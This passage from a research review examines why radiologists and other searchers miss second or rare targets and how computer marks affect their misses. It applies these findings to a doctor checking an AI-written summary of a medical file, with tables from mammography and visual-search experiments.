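Early stopping should mainly produce what Kundel and Nodine call search errors, where the reader never looked at the abnormality, rather than recognition or decision errors. But the review reports that eye tracking in Samuel's experiment showed radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. They had often looked for a long time at nodules they missed on otherwise normal X-rays, but had only glanced at those they missed beside another abnormality.

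Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, found even less evidence that radiologists hurried. Twenty radiologists looked at the area around a real abnormality for 9.4 seconds when they missed it in an X-ray with a nodule, and for 9.5 seconds when they detected it in the version without the nodule. These times are hard to reconcile with early stopping or with the brief glances in Samuel's data, though the area around an abnormality may include other things worth looking at.

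In other kinds of search, people more often miss a target because they never looked at it. When students search simple displays for a letter T among Ls, about half of second-target misses happen this way. For mammograms, *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24% to 36% of all missed lesions lie in areas the radiologist never searched. Drew, Vo and colleagues (2011), in *Searching in Three Dimensions*, found that misses in chest CT often came from never looking at the lesion. They suggest that someone who pauses on a slice may overestimate how much of it they have searched.

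The amount there is to look at could explain these differences. A radiologist can look over most of a single chest X-ray fairly quickly, so stopping early mainly reduces repeat looks. In a stack of slices, stopping early can leave whole regions unseen.

Stopping early can also be sensible. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* compares radiologists to people picking blueberries, who do best by moving to the next bush once the current one yields less than the average for the field. A radiologist with a queue of patients has a similar reason to move on, but missing a tumour is far more serious than leaving berries on a bush.

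### Similar targets and used-up attention

Two other explanations attribute the misses to what readers can see while they are still searching. One, the perceptual set theory, is that after finding one target people look for more of the same kind. Adamo and colleagues describe the strongest evidence, a simulated baggage check with nearly 100 types of target. People missed fewer second items when these shared the first item's colour or category, and fewest when the two were identical. But finding the first item still made people miss some identical second ones, so this bias can't be the whole explanation.

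Experienced readers may largely overcome the tendency to miss a second abnormality that differs from the first. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) tested 34 people with breast-imaging experience and 42 students on computer-generated breast images with up to two lesions, which could be masses or calcifications. Overall, participants found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone and 29.6% of the same lesions when they had already found another. Students found 36.7% of second lesions that were the same type as the first and 18.9% of those that weren't. Experienced readers found 29.4% and 29.8%, though they found lesions of the same type faster.

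The experienced readers were no more accurate than the students overall, and their false-positive rate was 56%. That suggests they couldn't apply much of their knowledge of real mammograms to these images, so the absolute numbers are probably a poor guide to performance in clinics. The images also contained only one shape of mass and one of calcification, which students could learn in a few practice trials.

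According to the resource depletion theory, a target takes up attention and working memory once it is found, leaving less for the next one. In work the review also covers, Cain and Mitroff removed the first target from the display as soon as people found it, and people missed fewer second targets. In a related experiment, the search ended after the first find, and the same display came back later without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as if it had always been the only one. Other experiments found that people are more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reach it about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, or if clutter surrounds it.

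Adamo and colleagues combined these ideas in their attentional template theory. In this theory, a found target becomes a mental picture of what to look for. The picture helps people find similar targets, but it uses up mental capacity and fades over time. The fading would explain why people who search for longer miss fewer second targets. Adamo and colleagues call the theory largely untested. The 2023 results for experienced readers fit it only partly. These readers found similar lesions faster, as the theory predicts, but did not show the predicted difference in misses.

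Most of the evidence for depletion comes from people with no medical training looking at letters on a screen. These experiments control the display well, but the letters are easy to recognise once someone looks at them. Learning to recognise a subtle tumour takes years, and even a trained radiologist can look straight at one and fail to recognise it.

### Faces hidden in a forest

Hollingworth and colleagues tried to combine the control of the letter displays with the difficulty of a medical image. Their participants searched photographs of forests and jungles for see-through human faces, each either happy or angry. An algorithm measured how closely each face resembled every patch of a photograph. The researchers put "faint" faces where the resemblance was high and "obvious" ones where it was lower. They made three versions of 36 photographs, with an obvious and a faint face, only the obvious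 face, or only the faint face. Each participant saw one version of each photograph. Another 24 photographs had one obvious face or none.

The 60 novices had 30 minutes for the 60 photographs. They clicked on each face they found, rated their confidence, and clicked an "X" when they thought there were no more. The researchers also ran a shorter version with 18 radiologists at a congress in Vienna.

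| | 60 novices | 18 radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the faint face when it was alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Found it when an obvious face was also there | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Expected rate after finding the obvious face first, if that had no effect | 55.4% | 66.3% |
| Actual rate after finding the obvious face first | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Novices missed 41.7% of faint faces that appeared alone and 51.9% of those that appeared beside an obvious face. Radiologists missed 31.5% and 50%, respectively. Both groups found about 95% of the obvious faces.

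The expected rates in the table are lower than the rates for faint faces alone because they include a correction from *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020). To measure how often people find the faint face after the obvious one, researchers usually keep only the trials where people found the obvious face first. This excludes the trials where people found the faint face first, probably because it was easier than average to see. The remaining faint faces are harder, so people would seem to do worse at finding them even if the obvious face had no effect.

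If the obvious face made no difference, novices would find about 58 of the faint faces in 100 scenes with both faces and miss 42. In the experiment, when novices found both faces, they found the faint one first about 12% of the time. Removing 12% of the 58 leaves 51 finds, but all 42 misses stay in. The expected rate is then 51 ÷ (51 + 42), or about 55%. Novices found 46.2%, so finding the obvious face first lowered their detection rate by about 9 percentage points, compared with 12 points without the correction.

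When Becker and colleagues applied the correction to two of their own data sets with modest effects, neither effect remained significant. In a data set from Adamo's group, it reduced the effect from 1.63 to 0.95 standard deviations, which is still large. Small effects in older studies that kept only the second finds may therefore be artefacts. Berbaum's experiments don't have this problem because they compare all readings of an image regardless of order.

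Hollingworth and colleagues then measured how long people searched before giving up. Novices who missed a lone faint face searched for 16.5 seconds on average, and those who found the obvious face but missed the faint one searched for 12.8 seconds, excluding the time they spent reporting a face. For radiologists, the times were 31.9 and 21.2 seconds. Because of a programming error, the researchers couldn't subtract the radiologists' reporting time, so the real difference between their two times was probably larger.

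After finding an obvious face, some novices kept searching for about 2 seconds on average and others for 21. Those who searched longer tended to find more of the faint faces in scenes with both (a correlation of 0.54), and the obvious face tended to reduce their detection rate by less (−0.32). The search times came from scenes with only an obvious face, so finding a second face couldn't have affected them. Still, people who search longer may also be more careful in other ways.

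This is the best evidence so far that early stopping matters, but early stopping probably doesn't explain the whole effect. When novices found a lone faint face, they took 7.7 seconds on average, well within even the shorter search. Stopping four seconds earlier should mainly make them miss the faces that take longest to find. Participants also made slightly fewer false clicks in scenes with two faces, which could reflect shorter searches or some of the reluctance that Berbaum's group found.

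The mix of scenes may also have encouraged early stopping. A faint face appeared in only a third of the scenes with an obvious face, but in half of those without one, so participants had less reason to keep searching after finding an obvious face than when they had found nothing. They got no feedback after the practice trials, so it is unclear how much of this pattern they learned.

The results for radiologists need more caution. Hollingworth and colleagues had estimated that they needed 40 participants for a reliable test, but they recruited 18, half of them residents. Each saw only six faint faces alone and six beside an obvious one. In total, they found 74 of the 108 faint faces shown alone and 54 of the 108 shown beside an obvious one, a difference of 20 faces. Finding faces in forests was also outside their expertise. The experiment shows that radiologists' training doesn't protect them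 from missing a second target in an unfamiliar search, but it doesn't measure how often they miss a second tumour.

### Attempts to prevent the misses

Tuddenham suggested that radiologists search systematically, for example from left to right. Berbaum's group came across something similar by accident. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, 20 readers described aloud what they were looking at, so that the researchers could distinguish failures of recognition from failures of judgement. The descriptions pointed mainly to failures of recognition, but speaking also seemed to protect readers from the effect. The researchers guessed that the readers had made up informal checklists to help them talk.

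They then tested a formal checklist. Adamo and colleagues' review says that checklists "did affect SSM error rates", but presumably they meant "did not", because the sentence contrasts this with a study where checklists helped. The original studies mostly support that reading. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) gave 20 readers a checklist and found no satisfaction of search, since adding a nodule didn't make the readers less accurate. But with or without the nodule, they were much less accurate than readers who had described their search aloud, with an ROC area of 0.68 against 0.75. Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't justify recommending a checklist.

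One possible reason was that readers had to turn away from the image to use the list. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, therefore had 20 radiologists work through a spoken checklist. Adding a nodule still made them more reluctant to report other abnormalities, by as much as before.

Checklists have worked better for less experienced people. In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, Kok, Abed and Robben (2017) split 40 students into two groups, gave one group a checklist, and had both read 18 chest X-rays. On X-rays with several abnormalities, the group with the checklist detected about half of the abnormalities, more than the group without it.

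Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, studied a related problem in which people search for specific objects and also for anything in a broad category such as "animals". People missed about a third of the category targets. Neither reminders nor separate questions about the specific and category targets helped. Making people confirm the presence or absence of every target on every trial reduced the misses markedly, but it took much longer and requires a complete list of what to look for.

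Technology that makes some abnormalities easier to see has not solved the problem. Contrast agents, dyes that make certain structures stand out, increased misses elsewhere in the image, perhaps because they drew attention away from the low-contrast areas. *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007) tested an ideal version of computer-aided diagnosis that marked every added nodule without error. The sixteen readers who saw these marks reported more nodules than readers in an earlier study without marks. But the nodule still reduced their detection of other abnormalities, from an ROC area of 0.68 to 0.65, about as much as in the earlier study. The readers also became somewhat more reluctant to report anything else, which Berbaum and colleagues thought might mean they searched less outside the marks.

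### What this suggests for someone checking an AI's output

None of these participants was checking an AI's work, so applying the results to the doctor's summary is an inference. A delay of half a second between two targets is unlikely to matter to someone who spends two minutes on each page. Early stopping and reluctance to report more don't depend on vision in the same way, so they more plausibly apply to the doctor. A 200-page file also resembles a CT scan more than a chest X-ray, because a doctor who stops early leaves most of it unread.

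In text, too, obvious faults might keep reviewers from seeing subtle ones. The most common fault in Qian and colleagues' test set is a wrong page number for a supported claim, which is easy to spot and mostly harmless. A doctor who corrects two of these has visibly done some checking, and may then approve the summary without noticing that it leaves out a bleeding disorder.

However, a false claim is evidence that the assistant made mistakes with this file, so a sensible doctor would respond by checking more, whereas a nodule doesn't make a radiologist distrust the X-ray. The doctor might also reject the whole summary, and then missing the second fault no longer matters, provided that someone checks the replacement from the beginning. The danger is greatest when the doctor corrects the one fault and approves the rest.

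Researchers could test this with Berbaum's design. One group of doctors would check a summary that omits an important condition, and another group would check the same summary with an obvious false claim added. If finding the false claim makes doctors more suspicious, the second group should catch the omission more often. If the second group catches it less often, researchers could check which pages those doctors opened after finding the false claim to see whether they had stopped looking. Cain and Mitroff's results suggest a third version, in which doctors correct the false claim and later check a clean copy as if for the first time.

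## Experiments on radiologists reading with a computer's marks

A doctor checking a summary usually sees the assistant's findings before searching the file, much as a radiologist using CAD searches an image with the software's marks in view. Marks on harmless tissue may lead to commission errors, such as calling a healthy woman back for tests, and unmarked cancers may lead to omission errors.

The psychologist Linda Skitka studied both errors around 2000 by giving students wrong computer advice in simulated aviation monitoring tasks. Her work suggested that people make omission errors because they watch less closely when a machine is monitoring the same thing. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues found signs of omission errors among professional mammogram readers too, in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Professionals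 might be expected to do better than students in a simulator, who have little experience and nothing at stake.

### Cancers without a mark

Alberdi and colleagues started from a British trial in which 50 readers had examined 180 mammograms both with and without CAD. On average, the marks did not significantly change the readers' sensitivity or specificity. But the software had failed to mark only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it fails.

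The group therefore assembled 60 new cases, half of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. The software had marked the right place in 10 of the 30 cancers, marked only harmless places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty readers from the trial (12 radiologists, 7 radiographers and a breast clinician) read all the cases with the marks. Nobody told them that the software now missed two-thirds of the cancers, up from less than a third.

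These readers called back 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% when readers used CAD in the trial. The marks might have misled them, or the cancers might have been unusually hard to see. To find out, the researchers gave the same cases without marks to 19 other readers, who called back 68% of the women with cancer. The table gives the share of correct decisions for each kind of case.

| | With marks (20 readers) | Without marks (19 readers) |
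| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, right place marked (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only wrong places marked (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, nothing marked (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, something marked (12 cases) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, nothing marked (18 cases) | 94% | 88% |

On average, readers with marks missed 4.6 more of the 30 cancers than readers without them. Of those additional misses, 2.3 were among the nine unmarked cancers, 1.4 were among the wrongly marked ones and 0.9 were among the correctly marked ones. Only the differences for unmarked and wrongly marked cancers were statistically significant.

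Marks on harmless tissue did not cause more false alarms. Readers with marks called back 8% of the healthy women whose mammograms had a mark, and readers without marks called back 13% of the same women. This software placed about two marks on an average case, so its users had a lot of practice at dismissing them. Overall specificity was 90% with marks and 86% without, which was not a significant difference. (The table's rows for normal cases average slightly higher, at about 93% and 88%, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

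### Whether the marks caused the misses

The researchers decided to run the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers with marks called back fewer women in every row of the table, and they did worse even on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. This gives some reason to worry that they were simply more reluctant than the other group to call women back, with or without marks.

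Such reluctance can be roughly modeled by assuming that how suspicious a case looks follows a bell curve, and that the readers with marks set their threshold about a third of a standard deviation higher. This reproduces four of the five rows to within about two percentage points. But it lowers the figure for unmarked cancers from 46% to only about 33%, and the readers' actual figure was 21%. So perhaps half of the drop on unmarked cancers is related specifically to the missing marks. The rest could come from a general reluctance, which may or may not have been an effect of using CAD.

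Alberdi and colleagues also classed six of the cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram, based on the judgements of six experienced readers who looked at them again knowing where each cancer was. Four of the six were among the nine unmarked cancers. With all six cases excluded, readers with marks called back 33% of the women with unmarked cancers, and readers without marks called back 54%. The difference was still significant, but it was now based on five cancers. Sixteen of the 20 readers with marks had called back the same one of these five women, so a single case accounted for about half of their correct decisions.

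Comparing the same readers with and without marks avoids the problem of unequal groups. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) did this in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, a reanalysis of the original trial. Using the readings without marks, they measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it and a reader's skill by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers called back 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled readers called back 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones (95% confidence interval 3 to 26 points). The trial's finding of no average effect could therefore conceal a small benefit to most readers and a large harm to the best ones. The software had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones.

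The harm to the best readers is doubtful, though. Povyakalo and colleagues drew the dividing lines after seeing the results, and chose the six readers by how well they had done without marks. Some of the six had probably been lucky in that session and would have done worse in another even without CAD. Without marks, the six called back 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers. A fall of 14.5 points takes them to about 26%, close to what one would expect if most of their advantage had been luck. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this kind of luck hadn't influenced their results much, because skill on their measure was not significantly correlated with sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08, which is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

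Together, the two analyses make it fairly likely that a missing mark can lead a professional to miss a cancer. They don't give a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

### Searching less, or taking silence as reassurance

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could mislead a reader. The reader might search an unmarked mammogram less carefully and never see the cancer. Or the reader might see something ambiguous, notice that the software hasn't marked it, and conclude that it is harmless. In the second case the reader is using the software to judge abnormalities, although its developers designed it only to help find them.

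The original trial offers some evidence that CAD reassured readers. When readers were unsure about a normal case without CAD, they tended to move closer to the correct decision with it, which was not to call the woman back. They did not improve in this way on cancers. However, readers gave a different decision on the same case about 28% of the time, so some of this movement could be chance.

Readers can reasonably be reassured when the software leaves a case unmarked. In each set of 60 cases in the trial, one or two cancers and 6 to 11 normal cases had no marks at all, so an unmarked case had an 8% to 25% chance of being cancer, well below the average for all cases. In the follow-up study, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases (33%) were cancers. Readers who relied on their experience from the trial would have been too relaxed about these cases, and at least some didn't notice the change. Only ten readers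 completed a questionnaire about it, but four of them thought the software missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before.

The two explanations call for different remedies. A doctor who never opens page 91 needs a reason to open it. But if the doctor reads about the bleeding disorder there and assumes the assistant left it out because it no longer matters, the remedy is a reason to doubt that assumption.

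Eye-tracking can help separate the two explanations. In a 2012 experiment, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe found that people searching a display looked at less of it when it had CAD-like marks. When a mark pointed to the wrong item, they were more likely to miss a target elsewhere. These results fit the first explanation.

*AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2025 study by Gommers and colleagues. They tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists looked longer at areas containing lesions. Their total reading time didn't measurably change, so they probably spent less time on other areas. Gommers also thought that low suspicion scores from the AI had reassured radiologists and let them move faster through clearly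 normal cases.

The study found no evidence that this reduced the radiologists' sensitivity, and their overall accuracy improved. Looking at less of an image does little harm if the AI directs attention to the right places. But the AI was accurate, so averages over 75 cancers mostly reflect cases it got right and are weak evidence of whether the radiologists caught the cancers it scored too low.

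### More reliable marks and worse misses

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) tested what happens when people learn that marks are usually right. Their 163 participants, most of them recruited online, looked for a letter T among Ls on a cloudy background that imitated breast tissue. One group saw no marks. In the other two groups, a red circle surrounded one letter in every display that had a T and in half of those that didn't. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time in one group and 25% of the time in the other.

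| | No circles | Circles right 25% of the time | Circles right 75% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all Ts found | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Found when the circle was on the T | – | 84% | 89% |
| Found when the circle was on an L | – | 62% | 42% |

The reliable circles helped people overall, but when one was wrong, people found far fewer Ts than they would have without circles. The unreliable circles did not cause this drop. People with reliable circles also stopped searching sooner. When a circle appeared on a display without a T, they answered after about 3.3 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for the group without circles.

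Giving up sooner was partly a sensible response to the odds. In this design, when the circle surrounded an L, a T appeared elsewhere in only 20% of displays with reliable circles, but in 43% of displays with unreliable ones. Participants were never told these odds, but their estimates at the end show that they had learned roughly which way the odds differed.

If people respond to AI assistants the same way, a better assistant would make fewer errors, but its users would miss a larger share of the remaining errors. The experiment doesn't show what people do when a machine marks nothing, because every display with a T also had a circle. Participants also lost nothing by missing a T, whereas a doctor who misses a bleeding disorder may harm a patient.

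### Radiologists who give the AI too little weight

In other experiments, radiologists paid too little attention to the machine's output. In the largest of these, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of various abnormalities in chest X-rays. In some cases the radiologists also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

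The AI on its own was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its estimates moved their own estimates towards it but didn't make them more accurate on average. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model that works with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

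Someone who combined the information correctly would give both terms a weight of 1, counting as evidence from the AI only what it adds to their own reading. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's output is eight times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. The radiologist's estimate should rise to 67%, but with the weights from the model it rises only to about 34%.

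The results fit better if radiologists not only underweight the AI's estimates but also treat them as an independent second opinion, although the AI has analyzed the same X-ray. A shadow that raises both the radiologist's estimate and the AI's then counts twice. With underweighting alone, seeing the AI's estimates would still help, though less than it should. But when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them. The AI therefore made radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain and more accurate when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

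These findings are compatible with Alberdi's, because a radiologist can give the AI too little weight on average and still follow it in cases where it is wrong. Agarwal's AI also gave a probability for each condition, so radiologists never had to interpret a missing mark. The closest equivalent is a probability near zero, which radiologists were right, on average, to find reassuring. That average doesn't show what happened in the few cases where the abnormality was present anyway.

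*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four radiologists acted as second readers for mammograms of 220 women. They saw the marks of a first reader, randomly either an AI or one of five other radiologists, and could accept, reject or add to them. Across 1,760 readings, the second readers missed 45 cancers. The first reader had also missed 32 of these, and the AI had correctly marked the other 13 but the second reader dismissed the mark. The second readers never dismissed a cancer that a human first reader had marked.

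Second readers had reason to be sceptical of the AI, which raised more false alarms than the human first readers. Their scepticism also helped them correct errors. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of the second reader deciding correctly were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI, mostly because second readers rejected its false alarms. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the marks came from an AI or a person.

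Across AI and human first readers, the second readers rejected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%). The experiment does not show whether marks discourage people from searching elsewhere, because it had no condition in which the second readers worked without marks, and a cancer that one reader has missed is likely to be hard for the next one too.

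Sossavi and colleagues contrast their readers' scepticism with earlier concerns about automation bias, citing a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. In that study, an AI suggested a standard rating of how suspicious each mammogram was, and radiologists' own ratings were less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The form of the advice may matter, because a radiologist can simply accept a suggested rating but still has to decide what a spot is when the computer only draws a box around it.

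### Marks that help readers find more

Marks can also help radiologists find more tumours. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026) had six radiologists look for liver metastases (tumours that have spread to the liver) in CT scans of 277 patients with colorectal cancer. When the radiologists reported only suspicious lesions, AI marks raised their sensitivity from 62.5% to 66.8%, while specificity stayed at about 90%. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the marks partly offset satisfaction of search, the tendency to miss further abnormalities after finding one.

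The same study shows that changing the instructions could achieve about as much. In other sessions the radiologists had to report every lesion, including harmless ones, and their sensitivity for metastases was about 68% with or without the AI. However, their specificity was lower, at about 83%, and they read more slowly. Without AI, the median scan took 38 seconds, compared with 18 when they reported only suspicious lesions. The AI cut the 38 seconds to 30, but saved only about a second when they reported only suspicious lesions.

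Yoon and colleagues conclude that the radiologists used the AI appropriately and didn't rely on it too much, because sensitivity rose without any loss of specificity. This doesn't rule out omission errors. The software found 91% of metastases that were at least 10 mm across and 46% of those between 5 and 9 mm. Overall sensitivity could have risen because radiologists found more of the marked metastases, even if they found fewer of the unmarked ones. Separate results for marked and unmarked metastases would settle the question. The company that developed the software funded the study and employs one of the authors, although the other authors controlled the data.

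### Reading first and seeing the marks afterwards

If marks distort a reader's search, one remedy is to hide them until the reader has finished, as US rules for CAD already require. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this on students without medical training. She taught them to recognise a few cancers, which she had inserted into normal mammograms, and gave them 1,000 images in each condition, 10% of which contained a cancer. Of the images with a cancer, 60% had a mark on the cancer, 20% had a mark on something else, and 20% had no mark.

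The same twenty students missed 29% of cancers when the marks appeared immediately and 21% when they had to answer before seeing the marks and could then revise. False alarms didn't differ significantly. The improvement came from images where the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was on the cancer, answering first raised misses from 6% to 11%, a drawback that matters more when the marks are right more often. Kunar suggests that some students stuck to their first answer even when the mark contradicted it.

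Reading first made no significant difference for cancers without a mark, where Alberdi and colleagues had found the largest drop. The benefit for wrongly marked cancers may also be smaller than it appears. Students spent 1.3 seconds on their first look and only about half a second on their second, so they weren't searching the image again. Kunar thinks they often trusted the mark and changed their answer to "cancer". Because they only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where it was, this counted as correct even if they were looking at harmless tissue. In a clinic, further tests might still find the real cancer, but a biopsy of the wrong spot might not.

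Knowing that marks will come later could also make the first reading less thorough. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of an image when they expected to see CAD marks afterwards than when they worked without CAD. Kunar's students who read first still missed fewer cancers overall, but only compared with students who saw the marks at once.

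In another experiment, Kunar let students choose whether to see the marks after their first answer, and they chose to on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically (32% vs. 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% vs. 30%).

Reading first is practical for mammograms because a mammogram takes little time to read. The doctor would have to read all 200 pages before opening the summary, which removes most of the reason for having one. The doctor could instead look through only the most recent letters and write down the important conditions before comparing them with the summary. These experiments didn't test that, and it would catch only omissions that those letters reveal.

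### Warnings about wrong marks

It would be much easier to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tried this with untrained participants and a similar task. In the first experiment, half the images contained a cancer or a benign mass. One group read that the marks greatly help people find cancers, and another read that the marks were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. Both groups relied on the marks to the same extent.

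In a second experiment, people in one group were warned that the marks were often incorrect and told to ignore them. This group missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms, than a group whose instructions recommended the marks. The two groups did equally well when the mark was on the cancer, perhaps because a bright red box is hard to ignore even when people try. The warning made no difference for cancers without a mark.

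The effect on misses was weak by Kunar and Watson's own statistical standards. They had told the comparison group to use the marks, so it is also unclear how much of the difference came from the warning and how much from this encouragement. Kunar and Watson then repeated the experiment with cancers in only 10% of the images, though in real screening fewer than 1% of mammograms show a cancer. The strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses.

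## Rare errors and tired checkers

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a computer's marks to mislead them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of images that contain a target. In the best-known demonstration, from 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial images of baggage. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. When someone checks an AI assistant, the targets are the assistant's faults, which developers are trying to make rare.

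### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

One of the two main explanations is that people who keep finding nothing learn that searching rarely turns anything up, so they give up on each image sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports this, reporting that people look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer.

The other explanation is that people demand more evidence before they call something a target, which is often sensible. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as likely to appear in an image with a cancer as in one without. If half of all images contain a cancer, an image with this shadow has a 91% chance of containing one. The chance falls to 53% if a tenth of all images contain a cancer, and to 9% if one in a hundred does.

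*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. That average is probably too high, because smaller studies found larger shifts, which can mean that researchers published mainly striking results. The finding also doesn't clearly show whether people demanded more evidence or looked at less of each image, since either would lead them to report fewer real targets and raise fewer false alarms.

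Some misses happen because people answer too quickly. In a 2007 experiment, Fleck and Mitroff found that people searching for rare targets often saw the target but had already pressed the key for "absent", and they corrected themselves when they could. In later experiments with harder images, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their answers.

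For the doctor with the AI-written summary, stopping sooner is probably the more serious problem. A doctor who doubts a claim can usually settle it by opening the cited page, but one who has opened hundreds of references and found them all correct has little reason to open the next.

### Known cancers in a clinic's ordinary work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect extends to professionals at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but didn't notice which cases these were. Even with the additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed a cancer. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing it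 was a study.

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. In the later session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12% on average. They also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The cancers they missed in the clinic were detectable. All six radiologists in the later session found seven of the 15, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

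The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain why radiologists missed more in the clinic, because they should have been more motivated when they believed they were reading for real patients. However, a false alarm in the clinic sends a healthy woman for more tests, while in the study it had no consequences, so radiologists had a reason to report more in the study regardless of prevalence. The sample was also small, and with 50 cancers, a 30% miss rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

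Demanding more evidence probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the usual bell-curve model, readers who cut their false alarms from 27% to 20% just by demanding more evidence would find about 83% of the cancers instead of 88%. The radiologists in the clinic found 70%. Shorter searches could explain the rest, but so could interruptions in the clinic or chance.

### What happens as the AI improves

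If people missed an AI's faults at the rates in Wolfe's experiment, checking 10,000 outputs would go like this:

| Outputs with a fault | Share of faults missed | Faults that get through | Faults that would get through if people still missed 7% | Outputs checked per fault caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 (50%) | 7% | 350 | 350 | 2 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 16% | 160 | 70 | 12 |
| 100 (1%) | 30% | 30 | 7 | 143 |

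A better AI still helps, but less than its fault rate suggests. Between the first row and the last, the fault rate falls by a factor of 50, while the number of faults that get through falls by a factor of about 12. The prevalence effect can't cancel an improvement this large, because even a checker who missed all 100 faults in the last row would let through fewer than the 160 that get through in the row above. More faults would get through with a better AI only if people reduced their checking by more than the improvement justifies, which can happen when checking is no longer worth its cost to whoever pays for it.

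The last column may matter more to the checker. When half the outputs are faulty, a checker finds a fault in about every second one. When only 1% are faulty, the checker goes through 143 outputs for each fault caught, which takes about 57 hours at 24 minutes per output.

All this assumes that laboratory miss rates carry over to people checking AI. The exact figures almost certainly don't, because they vary a lot even between similar tasks. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The searchers were playing a game in which they looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, compared with 70% in Wolfe's rarest condition, but only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

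These percentages are how often each kind of item appeared, so a checker might do well overall and still miss most faults of one rare kind. An assistant might often cite the wrong page but leave out a bleeding disorder only once in several thousand summaries. Similarly, architectural distortion, a sign of possible cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms.

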